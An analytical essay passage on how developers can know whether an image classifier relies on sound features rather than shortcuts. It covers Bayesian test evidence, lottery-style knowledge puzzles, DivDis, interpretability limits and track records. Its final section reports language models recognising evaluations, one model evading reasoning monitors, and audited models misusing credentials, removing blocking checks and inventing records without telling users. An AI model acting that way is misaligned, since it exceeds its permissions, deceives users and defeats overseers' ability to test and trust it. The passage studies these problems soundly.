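The odds that the model relies on tissue start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. By Bayes' rule, the engineers should multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio of any new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the model relies on tissue, divided by its probability if the model relies on the mark. All hundred models score 95% on validation, so that score has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 60%.

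Suppose 95% of tissue models pass a stress test and only 10% of mark models do. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 9.5, which raises the odds that the model is a tissue model to 14.25 and the probability to about 93%. The table shows how other results would change the probability.

| Evidence | Probability if tissue | Probability if mark | Likelihood ratio | New probability of tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
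| Validation score of 95% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 60% |
| One pass | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 93.4% |
| One failure | 5% | 90% | 0.06 | 7.7% |
| Two independent passes | 90.25% | 1% | 90.25 | 99.3% |
| Two passes with a shared weakness | 90.25% | 8% | 11.3 | 94.4% |

The last row shows why repeating the test would tell the engineers little. Some mark models may respond only to a bright mark, for instance, and pass the first test because the mark in its images is faint. If the second test uses images from the same scanner, most of those models will pass again. If 80% of them do, as assumed in the table, the second pass adds only one percentage point.

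A test also covers only the shortcuts somebody thought of. Suppose ten of the forty unsound models rely on chest drains, and the engineers don't know this. A drain model doesn't use the mark, so it passes the test as often as a tissue model does. After two independent passes, the engineers calculate that their model is 99% likely to rely on tissue, but the correct probability is 85%. Further tests of the mark could never raise the correct probability above 60/70, about 86%.

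### Is a high probability knowledge?

A developer at another hospital might have a pipeline that produces a sound model in 99 runs out of 100. If she trains one model and concludes without testing it that it is sound, she is probably right. But her reasoning resembles that of someone who holds one of a hundred lottery tickets and concludes, before hearing the result, that her ticket has lost. Many philosophers deny that the ticket holder knows her ticket has lost, however many tickets there are.

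On Pritchard's explanation, described earlier, the lottery player doesn't know that her ticket lost because her belief could easily have been false. Another explanation is that her belief is insensitive, because she would have held it even if she had the winning ticket. If Vandenburgh is right that we want knowledge before we stop investigating, the developer should test her model even though she is already 99% sure that it uses sound features.

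Counting a high enough probability as knowledge leads to trouble when people combine what they know. Suppose a hundred hospitals each deploy a different model from the pipeline, and exactly one of the models is unsound. If 99% is enough for knowledge, the developers of the sound models each know that their own model is sound. The remaining developer has the same evidence and is just as confident. Anyone who pooled their conclusions would infer that all hundred models are sound, which is false. Henry Kyburg, who raised this puzzle about rational belief in 1961, concluded that it can be rational to accept each of many claims without accepting all of them together.

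Denying that the ticket holder knows the ticket will lose also causes a problem. John Hawthorne discusses a person of modest means who seems to know that she won't be able to afford a safari this year. If she knows this, she could apparently deduce that she won't win a big lottery. Some philosophers therefore accept that people can know they will lose, others deny that she knows about the safari, and others deny that deduction always extends knowledge. David Lewis held that the standard for "knowing" depends on the conversation. On his view, an engineer could truthfully tell a colleague that she knows the software will work tomorrow, but could not truthfully say so to an auditor who has just mentioned the bad seed.

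We don't have to choose between these views if the developer has evidence about her own model. The first hospital's engineers have such evidence once their model has passed two independent tests. They and the developer are both about 99% sure, but a mark model would have passed both of the engineers' tests only 1% of the time, whereas the developer would have believed the same thing about any model her pipeline returned. The engineers are more like Pritchard's newspaper reader, who learned the result of the draw itself. One could still challenge their claim to know if a mark model could easily have passed.

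The hospital may be able to decide whether to use the model without knowing that it is a tissue model. With a 60% chance that it is, the hospital should expect 216 misdiagnoses per 1,000 patients at the new site. With a 99% chance, it should expect about 64, close to the 60 it would expect if it were certain. A 99% chance could therefore justify using the software, but it would not justify telling patients that the hospital knows how the software works.

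### Knowing without knowing that one knows

A user may gain knowledge from a model even when its developer doesn't know which feature it uses. A doctor with no reason to doubt the tissue model, for example, may learn from its answer that her patient is ill, just as she could learn the time from a working clock.

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka argued in 1962 that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it, which would rule out this combination. If he was right, the doctor who knows that her patient has pneumonia must also know that she knows it, and she could then infer that the software hadn't merely responded to a scanner mark. But neither she nor the developer has any evidence about that, so on this principle she doesn't know that her patient has pneumonia.

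Timothy Williamson argues against the principle that whenever someone knows something, they know that they know it. In his example, a man looks at a distant tree that is 20 metres tall and can judge its height only roughly. He knows that it isn't one centimetre tall. He also knows that if the tree were one centimetre taller than a given height, he couldn't tell by looking that it wasn't that height. If the principle is true, he knows that he knows the tree isn't one centimetre tall. Since he couldn't know this if the tree were two centimetres tall, he can deduce that it isn't two centimetres tall. The same reasoning rules out three centimetres, then four, and eventually 2,000, the tree's actual height. He would then know something false, which is impossible, so Williamson rejects the principle.

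The tissue model has a similar limit. Suppose the signs of pneumonia get slightly fainter with each X-ray in a series. If the model knows that the patient is ill in the clear cases, it must lose that knowledge at some point. Just before that point, it still knows that the patient is ill, but it is too close to losing that knowledge to know that it has it.

Some philosophers still defend the principle. They may deny that the man knows his limits so exactly, or that he can keep his knowledge through 2,000 deductions. They can also point out that it would be odd for the doctor to say, "She has pneumonia, but I can't tell whether I know that."

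Williamson's argument seems stronger to me than the appeal to how such sentences sound, because a person can be in a good position without being able to tell that she is. But his argument helps only the doctor and the model, not the developer.

### Tests that separate the features

The engineers therefore need tests designed to check whether the model uses sound features. D'Amour and colleagues describe three types of stress test, which the hospital could apply as follows.

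| Type of test | What the engineers do | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Compare accuracy on patients with and without the mark | They must know about the mark and have images in which it doesn't match the disease |
| Shifted | Measure accuracy on images from another hospital | The other hospital may share the shortcut |
| Contrastive | Change one thing in an image and see whether the answer changes | The editing may leave traces that affect the answer |

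A stratified test is useless at the first hospital if every patient there has either both diseased tissue and the mark or neither, but a contrastive test can still work. If the engineers erase the mark from a sick patient's image, a tissue model should still report pneumonia and a mark model should not. The engineers don't need to know the correct diagnosis, because erasing the mark doesn't change it. They should also erase an equally large patch elsewhere in the image, or use another control, in case the model reacts to the editing itself.

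A shifted test doesn't require anyone to have noticed the mark, but it usually produces an average, which can hide an important pattern in the errors. A model that is 90% accurate at a second hospital might make nearly all its mistakes on sick patients who haven't been treated yet. D'Amour and colleagues note that contrastive tests can support a more local analysis because they examine individual inputs.

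### Training models to disagree

By retraining with many seeds, the engineers can learn how often their pipeline goes wrong, but not which kind of model they deployed. They may not even discover that there is an alternative, because simplicity bias can lead every run to the same shortcut. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, therefore train models to differ on purpose. Their method, DivDis, uses one network with several output layers, called heads. Every head must fit the labelled training data, but training also pushes the heads to give different answers on a second, unlabelled set of images. The developer then obtains correct labels for a few images on which the heads disagree most, and keeps the head that does best on them.

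DivDis penalises the mutual information between two heads' answers on the second set, which measures how much one head's answers help to predict the other's. Suppose that half of the unlabelled patients have diseased tissue, half have the mark, and the two are unrelated. A tissue head and a mark head then agree on half of these patients, and their mutual information is zero because neither's answer helps to predict the other's. Two heads that always give opposite answers have the maximum mutual information, because each answer determines the other. Simply rewarding disagreement wouldn't work, because it would favour such a pair even though both heads rely on the same feature.

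Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of birds. In the training photographs, every water bird was in front of water and every land bird in front of land, so a model could succeed by using only the background. They scored each method on the combination of bird and background that it handled worst. Two independently trained networks scored 34.8%. Selecting between them with a few labels raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because neither had learned to rely on the bird. DivDis with two heads scored 82.4%. In a comparison of how many labels each method needed, DivDis with four labels did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128.

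They also used Shah's pictures, which join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. When the two always matched in training, existing methods did no better than guessing on new combinations, while DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy. A single label was enough to identify the better head. Maps of the image regions that affected each head showed that one depended on the digit and the other on the photograph, even though both gave the same answer. A person who knew the task was about vehicles could have used these maps to choose between the heads without any new labels.

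The hospital's engineers could use such heads to examine their deployed model. They would look for images on which the heads disagree, see which head's prediction the deployed model matches, and ask a radiologist which prediction is right. The images would have to come from outside the first hospital, as they would for comparisons between separately trained models.

Even suitable images may not be enough. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that methods of this kind are very sensitive to the mix of unlabelled data and can do much worse when the mix doesn't suit them. The hospital could have this problem if sick patients at the new site are still more likely to have the mark. The answers of a perfect tissue head and a perfect mark head would then not be independent, so training may push the heads towards other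 features. Adding more heads did not solve these problems in practice.

### Looking inside the network

Another approach is to examine the network's internal calculations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

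*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks have similar problems. Some attribution maps still look plausible after researchers replace a network's weights with random numbers. Probes, which are small models used to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity, can also succeed on random networks. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, so it might detect the scanner mark in a tissue model that doesn't use it. The paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised versions of the network and checking whether the trained network gives a clearly different result. Twenty randomised versions can be enough for a basic statistical test.

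Changing parts of the network and observing the effect is more informative, but even this may not give a unique explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network with two hidden layers of three units each that had learned XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that might compute XOR alone. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's outputs perfectly. They then described each unit in a circuit as a simple logical operation, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent descriptions per circuit.

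The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two ways of calculating XOR and looking for places in the network where changing the activity had the same effect as changing a step in the calculation. Both ways fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 places. Enlarging the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit descriptions from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. Choosing the simplest description still left more than one.

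Despite these results, developers may still be able to find out which features a model uses. All 85 circuits must use both inputs, because XOR can't be calculated from one input alone. The explanations therefore differ on how the network combines its inputs, but not on which inputs matter. If every good explanation of the hospital's model gave the scanner mark no role, the engineers wouldn't need to know which explanation was true. Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation only needs to help people predict and control a model. They also acknowledge that their networks are tiny, although they found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger one that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

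Redundancy could mislead the hospital more directly. Suppose its model has one pathway that detects diseased tissue and another that detects the mark, and either can trigger a diagnosis of pneumonia. When a patient has both, switching off the mark pathway doesn't change the diagnosis, so the engineers may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the mark. They would discover the mistake if they tested the model on a healthy patient with the mark.

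Explanations can also vary with the data that researchers use to find them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) searched for circuits in three language models, repeating each search on 100 random resamples of the data. They measured the overlap between the resulting circuits as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.56, which is roughly the overlap between two circuits of 20 connections that share 14. The two models with about a billion weights gave less stable results than the smaller GPT-2. Changing the search settings sometimes produced circuits with almost nothing in common.

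The researchers tentatively suggest requiring an average overlap of at least 0.8 before calling a circuit stable. They caution that unstable results don't prove several explanations are equally correct, because some of the variation may come from small samples and the approximations that make the search feasible. Either way, a single circuit diagram that leaves out the scanner mark is weak evidence that the model ignores it.

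### Is a record of success enough?

Perhaps the developer doesn't need to look inside the model. Grote and colleagues describe computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in trusting a model with a history of correct outputs. Its defenders list four safeguards: formal checks and benchmark results, tests under varied conditions, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert judgement. A stronger version would require only success in use.

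Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that a track record alone can't justify belief in a model's reliability, first because of underspecification, and also because real data often contain more rare and extreme cases than a test set would suggest. Networks are opaque, so scientists can't easily inspect them and discard the bad ones. Users of a mercury thermometer can rely on a well-understood physical process, but nobody has a comparable account of how a trained network reaches its answers. Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on such models, though on different grounds from those that justify trust in instruments or human experts.

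His argument is strongest against a record from the same source as the training data. Ten thousand correct diagnoses at the first hospital have a likelihood ratio of 1. At the new hospital, where tissue models are 94% accurate and mark models 55%, a short record can be decisive. If laboratory tests confirm 19 of the model's first 20 diagnoses there and contradict one, the likelihood ratio is

(0.94/0.55)¹⁹ × (0.06/0.45) ≈ 3,500,

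and the probability that the model relies on tissue rises from 60% to more than 99.9%. The new hospital is where the model has to work, so success there is just the right kind of evidence.

If doctors order laboratory tests only when the software reports pneumonia, this record won't show which sick patients the software misses. The record also applies only to the conditions that produced it, so a new scanner could make it obsolete. And if the tissue and the mark pointed to different diagnoses in only one patient in 1,000, a record of 1,000 patients would have a 37% chance of containing no such case.

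Vandenburgh would object that even a record of accuracy isn't enough for trust. A person who tells the truth 90% of the time and knowingly makes things up the other 10% is fairly reliable, but we shouldn't just believe whatever she says. A reliabilist could answer that we distrust her only because we can do better by checking, and that a hospital with no better option may reasonably use a model that is right 94% of the time. I think the reliabilist is right about using the model. But if the record contains no case in which the features conflict, the developer can't learn from it which one the model relies on.

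### Tests that models recognise

Companies that build frontier language models publish their test results in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covered help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and the model's behaviour as an autonomous agent. Without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products, the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model tested, but it also refused malicious requests least often. A model that helped everybody would get a perfect score on the legitimate tasks, so both results are needed to judge how well the model distinguishes good requests from bad ones.

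The assessments depend on judgement as well as scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a November 2026 commentary on a later model, thezvi complained that Anthropic gathers a lot of data without making clear what result would cross one of its thresholds.

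He also discusses a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. METR tested an early version of the model from which Mythos 5.2 was made, and that version was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. The hospital would face the same difficulty if an inspector tested last year's network, because the result would be relevant to this year's network only if the two were similar in the right ways.

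Language models, unlike image classifiers, can increasingly tell when they are being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, this ability grows with each generation. Its models notice made-up data or obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response, so a test that seemed realistic to one model may look artificial to the next. Signs of a test can therefore act as a shortcut. A model's good behaviour during evaluation may depend on these signs, which may be missing when people use the model.

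This can make a pass very weak evidence that a model is sound. Suppose again that 95% of sound models pass a test and that unsound models pass 10% of the time if they don't recognise it. If unsound models recognise the test 80% of the time and then pass as often as sound ones, their pass rate rises to 78%. The likelihood ratio falls from 9.5 to about 1.2, and a pass raises the probability that the model is sound from 60% to only 65%.

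Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, in a study that OpenAI cites, compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. Their beliefs about the test's purpose seemed to matter most. They succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those in which they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that the test cases matched the real ones only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

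These figures cover only what the models wrote, so they would miss any model that recognised a test without writing that it had. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and is better, in some tests, at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

Besides running fixed tests, OpenAI observes models during training and use, and gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures, according to Infobae. These agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked them, and invented records without telling the user. Such a search can uncover problems that nobody listed in advance, which a fixed test can't do. But a model may recognise an audit too, even one that OpenAI builds from real conversations,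 if the simulated replies from its tools are inconsistent. Catching a model misusing credentials is therefore much stronger evidence than finding nothing.
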